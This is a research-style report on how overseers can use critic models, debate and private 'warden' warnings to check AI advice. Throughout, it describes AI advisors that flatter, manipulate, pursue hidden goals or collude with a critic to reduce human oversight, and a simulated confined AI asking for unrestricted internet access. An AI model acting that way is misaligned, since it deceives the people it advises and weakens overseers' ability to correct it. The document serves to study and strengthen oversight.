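An overseer who doubts the advice could skip the critic and challenge the advisor. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study of Boston Consulting Group consultants who tried this while using GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Researchers from MIT, Harvard and Warwick recorded 4,339 prompts by 72 consultants who tried to validate the model's answers. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244, which may include those who never questioned the model.

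When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first produced more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. When they questioned it further, it combined claims about its credibility, logical arguments and appeals to rapport. It defended its answer more intensely as the consultants pushed harder, even when the answer was wrong.

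Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. If it had none, standing by a recommendation was not clearly a mistake. Walsh also doesn't report how many consultants accepted a bad recommendation because of the model's replies. The study is good evidence of how one older model argued, but weaker evidence of how current models affect decisions.

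Questioning an advisor is informative only if the advisor defends sound advice more often than unsound advice, however stubborn it is overall. If it stands firm 90% of the time in both cases, or gives way to every challenge, the overseer learns nothing from its reply. She also has to know what to ask. In the code-review case, an overseer who thought to ask about the security-critical files would already have found the missing option.

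An earlier experiment gives no sign that longer questioning helps. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed data from people who answered factual questions with a language model's help. Participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. People may ask more about harder questions, so this doesn't show that the extra conversation misled them.

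The overseer should still ask the advisor for its sources and calculations, because the critic can use them. The BCG researchers recommend separate "judge agents" that critique a model's output and raise counterpoints. This recommendation fits their findings, but Walsh presents it as advice and reports no test of it.

### Same model, same developer or another developer

A second instance of the advisor is the easiest critic to set up. It starts without the advisor's conversation, so it has no earlier answer to defend. In the summarisation study, a critic helped even though it was the same model as the summariser. But a second instance has the same training as the advisor, so it probably has many of the same gaps. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants researched GPT-4's answers online, and half also had GPT-4's guidance on how to check them. The guidance gave no overall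 advantage, and both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

The usual reason for choosing a different model as the critic is to avoid correlated errors. Two models have correlated errors if one is more likely to be wrong when the other is wrong, or if they tend to make the same mistake. A critic that would have given the same bad advice will probably miss what is wrong with it.

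*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on a set with more answer choices, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

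Choosing a model from another developer reduced the overlap only modestly and did not guarantee different errors. After allowing for other factors, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, by 2.2 percentage points on the first set and 6.6 on the second. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their developers and designs differed. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

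In the same study, Kim and colleagues had AI models mark other models' answers. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as right when they made the same mistake themselves. The bias was largest for models from the judge's own developer. This is the best reason to choose a critic from another developer, though the evidence comes from questions with fixed answers.

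Forecasting errors are closer to the problem of overstated confidence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, while human forecasters typically show 0.1 to 0.3. If *n* forecasts have errors of equal variance and average correlation *r*, averaging them leaves a fraction (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of a single forecast's error variance. For three forecasts, that is 85% at a correlation of 0.77 and 47% at 0.2. Agreement among these three models should therefore add little to an overseer's confidence in a forecast. The comparison with humans is rough, because the human figures come from an earlier study and a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong at once.

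### Pooling objections instead of voting

Several critics can be useful even when their errors are correlated, provided that the overseer does not simply count votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. A vote would discard a correct objection that only one critic made, but an overseer who reads the evidence for each objection can keep it.

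Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found that several AI systems together caught many more errors than any one of them alone. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering text and others by deleting it, and gave the papers to models from three developers and two commercial review tools. The best single system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

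Pooling also produces many comments to check. The 11 systems and settings in Litvak's results made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, counting duplicates, or about 364 per paper. He did not measure how many were false alarms. An AI model decided which comments matched a planted error, and he only spot-checked its decisions. An overseer would need to merge duplicates and apply a strict standard of relevance before reading such a list.

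The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. AI systems are likely to share a similar weakness in spotting omitted options, so even a critic from another developer needs to list the options before it sees the advice.

If a decision justifies only one critic, a sensible default is a strong model from a different developer, with direct access to the records. A much weaker model would be a poor choice even if its errors were more independent, because experiments comparing critiques with debate suggest that a critic must outperform the person or model judging. If the company cannot send its records to another developer, a fresh instance of the advisor with the full log may be better than an outside model with only a summary. Critics working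 from the same summary will share its gaps, even if the critics come from different developers.

### Collusion between advisor and critic

The two models could also collude, meaning that the critic recognises a fault but does not report it because it shares an aim with the advisor. This differs from a correlated error, in which neither model notices the fault. Better records can help a critic notice faults it would otherwise miss, but they will not make a colluding critic report them.

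Suppose, in the code-review case, that training had left both models with a preference for less human oversight. The advisor would omit the option of reviewing only security-critical files, and the critic would raise two harmless objections about sample size. If they were instances of the same model, they would not need to exchange messages, because each could expect the other to favour the same outcome. The critique would look independent to the overseer but leave the advisor's slant in place.

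Jain and colleagues mention sabotage of the rating process by scheming models as a reason not to rely fully on AI raters, but their experiment did not test it. Saunders and colleagues found a gap between models' ability to recognise flaws and their ability to state them. This may be because a model cannot put a flaw into words, so the gap is not evidence of collusion. Collusion remains a possibility to guard against with the models in these studies.

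Nanotechnology and AI researcher Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people can prevent even very capable AI systems from colluding. He proposes using several systems with different training, knowledge and tasks, with some proposing answers and others looking for faults. Limits on memory and communication make it harder for them to coordinate. Successful deception would then require every critic to share the aim, recognise the opportunity and expect the others to stay silent, because one critic that reports the fault with evidence is enough to expose it.

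Drexler's argument depends on how separate the systems are. Let *c* be the share of faults that some common cause keeps every critic from reporting, and let *m* be the chance that each critic independently misses any other fault. With *k* critics, the chance that none reports a fault is *c* + (1 − *c*)*m*<sup>*k*</sup>. If *m* is 30% and *c* is zero, three critics all miss a fault 2.7% of the time. If *c* is 10%, that rises to 12.4%, and a fourth critic lowers it only to 10.7%. Shared ignorance and shared aims would both raise *c*. The studies of correlated errors suggest that shared ignorance is common among current models, but they do not show that the models share aims, so they weaken the argument without refuting it.

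An overseer can meet some of Drexler's conditions by using models from different developers, starting each critique without memory of earlier cases, and giving the advisor no direct channel to the critic. The wording of the advice could still carry a signal that another instance of the same model would recognise. Having a third model paraphrase the advice would remove many such signals, but it would change the emphasis and stated certainty that the critic has to judge. For this task, it is safer to show the critic the original wording and to choose a critic that is less likely to share the advisor's aims.

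## Choosing between a single critique and a debate

A critic can respond to the advice once, or the advisor can reply and the two models can keep arguing while the overseer reads. The longer exchange is a debate, in which two models argue against each other before a judge, who is a person or a weaker model that has to decide which answer is right. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes debate as a way to get advice safely from highly capable AI systems, which is close to the overseer's problem. But each extra round takes more of her time and gives both models another chance to persuade her.

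### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the procedure in five steps:

1. Both models receive a question.
2. Each model states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
5. One model's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

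The debate proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, because an opponent needs only one objection that the judge can follow to defeat a false answer. If the claim holds and both models argue as well as possible, telling the truth is the best strategy, and the judge can settle questions that she could not answer alone. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether the claim is true in a given setting.

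One of their theoretical examples, about counting prime numbers, also applies to the code-review case. Suppose the advisor claims that exactly 20 of the month's 1,000 changes contained a fault, and the critic disputes the total. At 15 minutes a change, the overseer would need 250 hours to recount. In a debate, the advisor gives separate totals for the first 500 changes and the last 500. If the overall total is false, at least one of these must be false too, and the critic says which. The advisor then splits that half in the same way. After ten splits only one change is left, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024, and the overseer can settle the dispute in 15 minutes by reading it.

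In general, *n* rounds can settle a count over 2<sup>*n*</sup> items. Irving and colleagues proved a broader result for ideal debaters and a judge with limited computing time. If the judge can only check one model's answer, she can settle problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to verify. With debate, she can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is probably much larger than NP.

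The recount works only if the critic knows which half is false. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes how this can fail, a problem Barnes and Christiano identified in 2020 and called obfuscated arguments. The debater with the wrong answer builds a long, complicated argument, and its opponent can't find a short rebuttal. The judge must also be able to inspect whatever the dispute comes down to. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss, which nobody can usefully debate if the coin stays hidden.

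"AI safety via debate" reports one experiment, which used images of handwritten digits. Two programs took turns revealing pixels to a classifier, which had to name the digit from those pixels alone. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The programs could not falsify pixels, so a dishonest one could mislead only by choosing which to reveal, much as slanted advice does. However, a classifier reading pixels is very different from a person reading arguments.

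Irving and colleagues also intended debate mainly as a way to train models. After training, a user could take a model's opening answer without running the debate. An overseer who stages a debate about a particular decision is using it differently, so the later experiments with people are a better guide to what she can expect.

### The early experiments

In most later experiments, the researchers chose a question with one right and one wrong answer and assigned one answer to each debater. Many of these experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer without an opponent. In most of these comparisons, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

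The first tests of debate with human judges found no benefit. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues ran two experiments, both published in 2022. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, judges read one argument for each of two answers to a question about a long text. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* added a counter-argument on each side. People wrote the arguments, and the judges had up to five minutes with the text. Judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with the text and selected quotations, and 72.2% of the time when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that could be chance. Quotations had improved accuracy in the earlier experiment, so judges benefited from the evidence but not measurably from the arguments.

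*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used the same set of questions and did find a benefit. According to the *Self-Play* paper, the 2023 researchers gave three explanations: judges could question the debaters, they chose when each debate ended, and they could not read the text at all. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also hid the text from judges but used AI debaters. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, report that non-expert human judges reached up to 88% accuracy in that experiment.

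Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate with weaker models judging stronger ones on mathematics, code and logic. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) summarise the results as weak or null when the judge had all the information, and suggest that some of the earlier gains from debate came from debaters quoting a text that the judge could not read. An overseer who has the full review log is therefore less likely to benefit from a debate than one who relies on the models to report what is in it.

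### What debate does for human judges

Rahman and colleagues tested debate on people who already had opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether factual claims about the disease were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Each person gave an initial answer, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again. The models had reference sources to cite, and the judges could ask questions. They ran 448 sessions of each kind.

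Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The final gap of about 10 points was statistically significant. Among people with mainstream views, debate raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9%. Sceptical people improved with both, from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% with consultancy, and the final gap between the two procedures could be due to chance. Debate helped both groups by about 7 points, and its advantage was larger in the mainstream group because consultancy lowered accuracy there.

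In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used less familiar topics, such as supersonic aircraft and exascale computing. Their five experiments involved 507 people, including 92 in the main debate condition and 80 in consultancy. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played every debater and consultant. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, an increase unlikely to be due to chance, and went from 51.25% to 48.75% with consultancy.

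These figures may overstate the benefit of debate, because the two groups started 10 points apart. The debate group started almost 9 points below the 50% expected from guessing, so it could have gained that much by guessing the second time. Carro and colleagues don't report a direct test of debate against consultancy for their human judges. A rough calculation from their counts gives a final gap of 8.9 points, with a 95% interval from about −6 to 24, so the two procedures may not differ in their final results.

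A fairer comparison separates people by whether their first answer was right. The last two columns of this table come from the counts and percentages in the two papers.

| Procedure | Accuracy before and after | Right first answers that became wrong | Wrong first answers that became right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (Rahman and colleagues) | 63.2% to 70.1% | 15% | 45% |
| Consultancy (Rahman and colleagues) | 61.4% to 60.0% | 31% | 46% |
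| Debate (Carro and colleagues) | 41.3% to 57.6% | 11% | 35% |
| Consultancy (Carro and colleagues) | 51.25% to 48.75% | 44% | 41% |

In both studies, debate corrected wrong answers no more often than consultancy did, but people kept more of their right answers with debate. This pattern is much harder to explain by the different starting points. It suggests that when an overseer's first view is sound, a critic may stop a persuasive advisor from talking her out of it.

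Neither study shows that the back-and-forth caused this effect. Debate gave people arguments from two models instead of one, so they may simply have seen more evidence. The conditions in the second study also differed because participants questioned the consultant themselves but read a finished debate.

Consultancy also makes a single advisor look worse than an ordinary one would, because the consultant was wrong about half the time by design. In the COVID-19 study, people ended up agreeing with the consultant in 84% of sessions when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. These rates are very close to those for investors advised by the Bayreuth chatbot. If they stayed the same for an advisor that was right with probability *q*, the share of correct decisions would be 0.84*q* + 0.37(1 − *q*). That share would exceed debate's 70.1% once the advisor was right about 70% of the time. A debate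 that gives equal standing to a good advisor's answer and a wrong alternative could therefore lead to worse decisions than the advice alone.

### Models as judges

Some organisations may want a model to judge the exchange before a person sees it. Results for such judges are mixed. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o judges did best when the researchers gave both them and the debaters the human participants' views and backgrounds. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 70.1% for people.

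Carro and colleagues found no such consistent benefit. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance, and the accuracy of Google's small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The order of the arguments strongly affected the small open models. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second.

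Many of the larger models had probably learned the facts in training already, so debate had little to add. That prior knowledge is less likely in the overseer's case, because last month's review log is not in any model's training data. Even so, a model that picks whichever argument comes first cannot replace her judgement, and anyone who uses a model to choose between arguments should run each case in both orders.

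### The critic's first message does most of the work

Elasky and colleagues tested a setup closer to that of an advisor and a critic. One model answered a problem and defended its answer. A second instance of the same model, the critic, read the answer and chose whether to agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers compared this with open consultancy, in which the model argues for an answer it chose and there is no critic. Because the model chooses its answer, it is not handicapped by having to defend one it would not have given.

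The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers that a program can check. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones. If 74% of the advisor's answers are correct, a judge that always trusts the advisor is right 74% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 43 out of 100.

| Model that answers and criticises | Judge | Task | Gain from full debate over open consultancy | Gain from one critique over the answer alone | Judge did its own checking, without and with the critique |
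|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +18.5 | 94%, 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | +17.7 | 78%, 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | +14.0 | 98%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −1.6 | 67%, 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +2.3 | 61%, 25% |

Gains are in macro-F1 points, and the last column covers a reviewed sample of correct verdicts. Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. Where it helped, the judges' approval rate for wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected correct answers about as often as before. Mistaken critics had mostly endorsed wrong answers rather than invented objections to right ones. Their freedom to agree may have contributed to this pattern, which supports a brief that lets the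 critic answer "no material objection".

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that held in the successful pairings but not in the others. First, the critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. All five models were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that ability was not enough. Second, the judge has to treat the critique as a claim to check. In the two unsuccessful pairings, judges checked much less themselves once they had a critique, and their explanations tended to summarise it.

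Because the two conditions failed together, the main comparison can't show how much each one matters. A further test is evidence that the first does. The researchers kept the critiques from the first pairing but replaced the judge with a model as large as the critic. The gain from debate over open consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge did much better than the original judge without the critic and about the same with it.

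The size of the gain also depended on the judge's instructions. The original prompt included an instruction to treat the answering model's defence as biased. With a simpler prompt that left out this and three other instructions, the smaller judge in the first pairing did better without a critic than it had under the original prompt, and the gain from debate halved to 7.3 points. General instructions to be sceptical may therefore have made this judge worse, in which case part of the critic's apparent benefit came from offsetting this effect.

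The most useful result for an overseer is that the later rounds of debate made no measurable difference to the scores in the three successful pairings. The researchers removed every speech after the critic's opening response, so the judge saw only the answer and one critique. The verdicts matched those after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. In the first pairing, the judge scored 84.6 with one critique and 83.3 with the full debate. A second consultant, unlike a critic, brought no measurable gain in one test and lowered the score in another.

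Five pairings are a small sample, and every judge was a model working on code or logic. A person may learn more from a reply than these judges did, or be more easily misled by it. The critic and judge also always came from the same developer, so the study didn't test a critic chosen because its blind spots differ from the judge's. The first condition is therefore best read as a warning about a critic that is weaker than she is and likely to make the same mistakes.

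### When a reply from the advisor is worth its cost

One critique is a sensible default. It is quicker to read than a full debate, and it worked as well in the only one of these studies that compared the two. The overseer should check the critic's main piece of evidence before deciding whether she needs to hear more. In the code-review case, she can filter the log for security-critical files and confirm in a few minutes that they account for 16 of the 20 rejections, and a reply from the advisor could not make that count more certain.

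A reply to an objection can make the overseer's decision worse. Suppose the objection is valid with probability *v*, and she would accept it if there were no reply. The reply leads her to reject it with probability *e* if it is invalid and *d* if it is valid. If wrongly accepting an objection is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the reply helps only if (1 − *v*)*e* is greater than *vd*.

Suppose 90 of 100 objections are valid. If the advisor's replies persuade the overseer to reject half of the 10 invalid objections (*e* = 0.5) and a tenth of the 90 valid ones (*d* = 0.1), they correct 5 mistakes and cause 9. With a critic this reliable, *e* would have to be more than nine times *d* for replies to be worth reading. If only half the objections were valid, *e* would only have to exceed *d*. Replies are therefore most useful for doubtful objections, especially when the overseer can't easily check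 the evidence herself.

Replies are also worth having when the advisor knows something the critic doesn't. Suppose the company plans to bar the agent from security-critical files next month, and the advisor has the memo announcing this, while the critic has only the log. The critic's proposal to review those files would solve a problem that is about to disappear. A reply that cites the memo could change the decision, and the overseer can open the memo to see whether it supports the claim. For a decision that is hard to reverse, she might ask for a reply even when she expects the objection to stand, as long as the reply gives her something new to check.

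The overseer should keep her request to the advisor narrow. She can ask it to answer one named objection, cite the record that supports its answer, and say plainly if the critic is right. Carro and colleagues did not let their consultant concede, which suits an experiment with assigned answers but would hide useful information from an overseer. She should also keep the advisor from adding new arguments for its recommendation, since each would need its own critique.

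After the first reply, another round is justified only if it makes the dispute easier to settle. In the recount of 1,000 changes, each exchange halves the number in dispute, so ten rounds save a lot of work. But two models arguing about whether a rejection rate is "acceptable" may be no closer to agreement after ten rounds than after one. The answer depends on how much risk the company is willing to take, and the overseer has to decide it herself.

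If a decision is important enough for further effort, an overseer might consult a colleague instead of running another round. Carro and colleagues found that discussion among people who had read the same debate left accuracy at about 62% to 63%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. The overseer should therefore get the colleague's verdict before they discuss the case, and should not treat their growing confidence as evidence that they are right.

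### Why two fixed answers cannot reveal a missing third

In Irving and colleagues' original proposal, the second debater could improve on the first one's answer. In their example of a debate about where to go on holiday, Alice proposes Alaska. Bob can win by naming somewhere better, so he proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who had heard only from Alice might never have considered Bali.

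But the same rules penalise a debater for raising a third option later. If Alice answers Bob by switching to Hawaii, she loses, even if Hawaii is the best choice. This makes sense in training, where the threat of losing teaches a model to open with its best answer. But an overseer facing a real decision would still want to hear about Hawaii, even late in the debate.

The language experiments gave critics even less opportunity to propose a new option. The reading questions had two candidate answers, the COVID-19 claims were either true or false, and Carro and colleagues offered a pair of statements. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' study could choose their side, but they only judged the existing answer. These studies measure how well a judge chooses between the answers she receives, so they can't show whether a critic would have supplied a missing one.

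In the code-review case, a debate of this kind would assign one model to argue for reviewing every change and the other for reviewing none. The first would probably point out that reviewers rejected 16 of the 100 security-critical changes. The second would point out that they rejected only 4 of the other 900. An alert overseer might conclude from both facts that only the security-critical files need review. But neither debater has a reason to suggest this, because each wins only if the overseer chooses its assigned answer.

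Fixed sides can also distort emphasis, because a debate gives each side the same number of turns even when the evidence strongly favours one. The experiments record only whether the judge picked the right answer, so they do not measure whether she understood how strong the case for it was.

There is slightly more evidence on confidence. Rahman and colleagues compared people's stated confidence with their accuracy using the Brier score (the average squared gap between the two, so lower is better). People scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, while always saying "50%" would score 0.25. They remained overconfident after both procedures. The study measured people's certainty about their own answers, so it doesn't show that they would notice when an advisor sounds too sure.

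An overseer who wants a debate can avoid the worst of these limits by having the critic list the options before it sees the advice. Both models should then be free to argue for any option on the list, add another, or agree with each other.

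## Warning the overseer during a conversation with the advisor

Advice often comes in a conversation instead of a finished text, with the overseer and the advisor narrowing the decision down over ten or more turns. This gives a slanted advisor several chances to influence the overseer, and it can fit each message to her last reply. If a critic waits for the final recommendation, she may already have made up her mind. The critic could instead read along and send her notes that the advisor can't see.

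Three experiments from 2026 tested such warnings with people. They are the most direct evidence on steering, because they measured what people chose or believed after an advisor had tried to push them towards something.

### Private warnings against an advisor with a hidden goal

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to make four decisions, each after a conversation of 9 to 11 turns with an AI advisor. In two of the four, chosen at random, the advisor had a hidden goal, and in the other two it gave honest help. Some participants also had a critic, which the paper calls a warden. The advisor ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the critic on the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

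After each of the advisor's messages, the critic either sent the participant a private note or stayed silent. It could not block or rewrite anything, and it did not see the advisor's private reasoning. It was instructed to step in for signs such as false urgency, suspicious claims, growing pressure after a refusal, or attempts to bypass a procedure. It was to stay silent if the request looked routine, the participant was coping, or it had nothing new to add. Each note contained a risk level (medium or high) and a warning of two or three sentences with one concrete action.

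Advisors with a hidden goal got the decision they wanted in 65.4% of cases without the critic and 30.4% with it.

| Decision | What the slanted advisor wanted | Fall in its success rate with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which of three funds to invest in | A fund with a high broker's fee and a lower expected return | 45 points |
| What access to give a coding assistant | The person's whole home directory | 39 points |
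| Which strategy to present to a board | A bold plan that would probably pay less | 38 points |
| Which of two candidates to hire | The weaker one | 19 points (not significant) |

Without a critic, the advisor did about as well in hiring as elsewhere, so the smaller fall seems to come from less effective warnings. Hiring may also be harder for a critic to check, because how much a candidate's weakness matters is a judgement, while a fund's expected return can be calculated and a request for a whole home directory is easy to point out. The sample was also small. With two slanted conversations per person, each decision had about 60, split between people with and without the critic, which is too few to tell a 19-point fall from chance.

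The 65.4% does not show how much the advisor influenced people's choices, because no group decided without an advisor. Some participants may have preferred the bold plan or the weaker candidate from the start. The comparison between people with and without the critic doesn't have this problem.

A more serious limit for an overseer is that, in three of the four decisions, participants could already see the options, so the experiment could not test whether a critic would reveal a missing one. The debate experiments share this limit.

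### What the warnings cost when the advisor was honest

With honest advisors, the share of good decisions was 8.6 percentage points lower when the critic was present. Discrimination between honest and slanted advice still improved by about 26 points, because people became 35.0 points less likely to follow slanted advice. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the critic does more good than harm when more than about one conversation in five is slanted.

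Most of the loss came from hiring and investment. An honest consultant who compares two candidates has to mention the weaknesses of both, and the critic too often mistook this for steering. In one note, it objected that the advisor was raising doubts about a candidate just after the participant had expressed a preference. But doubts are most useful at that point, and a critic reviewing the choice would raise them too.

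In the investment task, the participants' stated goal was to maximise their returns. Some still leaned towards the fund with the least bad worst case, and honest advisors pointed them back to the one with the best expected return. The critic described this as possible manipulation, which strengthened the participants' original leaning. In its notes, the critic even took opposite sides on a fund called Anchor. It told one participant, whose advisor was slanted, to stick to the calculations that favoured Anchor, but warned another that an honest advisor kept emphasising it.

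The brief probably explains part of this, because it listed manipulative tactics but lacked an instruction to work out which option was best. A critic that looks only at how hard an advisor pushes will object to an honest one that pushes for a good reason. Calculating the expected returns before the conversation would let the critic tell honest advice from manipulation, just as listing options in advance helps it notice a missing one. Wachowiak and colleagues plan to improve their critic by refining its prompt or training it for the task.

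The 8.6 points also include some decisions that were not clearly worse. In the file-access task, participants with a critic were less willing to grant an honest assistant the folder it needed. In the transcripts, they usually offered something narrower, such as uploading particular files or pasting in the text. This is the closest the experiment came to an omitted option, because people who were warned that a request was too broad thought of a narrower one themselves. In the board task, the critic moved people with honest advisors towards the better plan.

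Participants rated their trust in the critic at 3.9 out of 5. When people trust a critic this much, its correct warnings can do good, but its false alarms can also do harm.

### What simulated conversations add

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which a language model took the person's place. A few of the 14 scenarios were close to an overseer's work. In one, a confined AI system asks its safety operator for unrestricted internet access. In another, a researcher presses a safety reviewer to approve a model despite three unresolved test findings.

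In the simulated conversations, slanted advisors reached their goal 34.7% of the time without a critic and 12.3% with one. The critic also lowered honest advisors' success rate by 14.8 points. The drop for slanted advisors was about 1.5 times the drop for honest ones, compared with about 4 times in the experiment with people.

Stronger critics did only slightly better. Slanted advisors succeeded 13.5% of the time against a critic no more capable than the simulated person, 12.8% against one of intermediate capability and 10.8% against one as capable as the advisor. Only the difference between the weakest and strongest critics was statistically significant. This seems to conflict with Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their critics had to decide whether a program was correct, whereas a model may be able to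 notice pressure in a conversation even if it could not solve the underlying problem.

The measure also makes weak critics look better than they are, because it counts only how often slanted advisors succeeded. A critic that objected to every message would score well.

The simulations also tested a cheaper alternative, in which the simulated person had no critic but was told to watch for manipulation. This worked fairly well, though several critics did better. Two small models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemma 3 4B, struck the best balance between stopping slanted advisors and sparing honest ones. Before paying for a critic, an organisation should therefore compare it with a short written instruction.

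Warnings worked better when the critic could explain the problem. Slanted advisors succeeded 23 percentage points more often when the critic could send only a fixed notice that there was a risk.

The critic sent more than twice as many high-risk notes when the advisor was slanted, but medium-risk notes were 15 points more common when the advisor was honest, so a medium-risk note was, if anything, a sign of an honest advisor. Hiding medium-risk notes might remove many false alarms with little downside, although nobody has tested this with people.

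The researchers caution that the simulation behind these comparisons is a way to compare designs, not a substitute for human participants. When they reran the four decisions from the human experiment with models in place of people, no single model predicted the human results well, because each model's decisions varied too little from run to run. Averaging several models still left many differences. The largest was that the models followed the warnings much more closely than people did, except in the investment task. It is therefore plausible but unproven that a full explanation would work better for an overseer than a fixed notice.

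### Whether a critic can recognise steering from the text

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger effect. The 488 participants each picked a topic on which they held no firm view, then exchanged seven to ten messages with an advisor that had a harmful hidden aim. Someone who asked about managing money, for example, might meet an advisor that favoured high-risk choices. For 238 of them, an interface called DISARM labelled the manipulative messages. After the advisor's third reply, a notice explained that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, these participants could open any labelled message to see the manipulative passage, the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it.

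Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Without labels, they moved 15.3 points towards the belief the advisor was promoting, compared with 3.3 points (78% less) with labels.

However, the labels came from the manipulating model's own plans. Before each reply, the model committed to a plan that named its tactic and incentive, if any, and DISARM turned this plan into a label. Smith and colleagues chose this design to measure the effect of disclosure separately from errors in detection. An overseer can't expect a slanted advisor to provide such a plan.

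The researchers had first tried to detect manipulation from the conversation alone. Two of them and a language model each labelled the same 100 replies. They measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two people agreed only moderately with each other (0.352 to 0.486), and the model's agreement with them was barely better than chance (0.010 to 0.106).

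The 78% is therefore an estimate of what nearly perfect detection could achieve. It also doesn't account for false alarms, because every advisor in the study was manipulative. A blanket warning might have protected participants just as well.

This result is hard to reconcile with *LLM Wardens*, where the critic also had only the text and still halved the advisor's success. One reason may be that the critic only had to decide whether to send a warning, while the DISARM classifier had to identify tactics from a list of 17 and incentives from a list of five. A warning that names the wrong tactic can still lead a person to reexamine the advice. The decisions in *LLM Wardens* also came with facts that the critic could cite, such as fees and folder names. Finally, Smith and colleagues made their advisor subtler after people in early interviews saw through it. None of these explanations has been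 tested. The first would also explain the false alarms, since a coarse detector flags honest persuasion too.

Detection was much easier in the third experiment. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an advisor running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The advisor gave ordinary help in 18 of its 28 messages and followed an instruction to steer in the other 10. A separate model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, read only the text and agreed with this script about 80% of the time (a kappa of roughly 0.59). Two human coders agreed with each other at 0.78 on whether a message contained manipulation.

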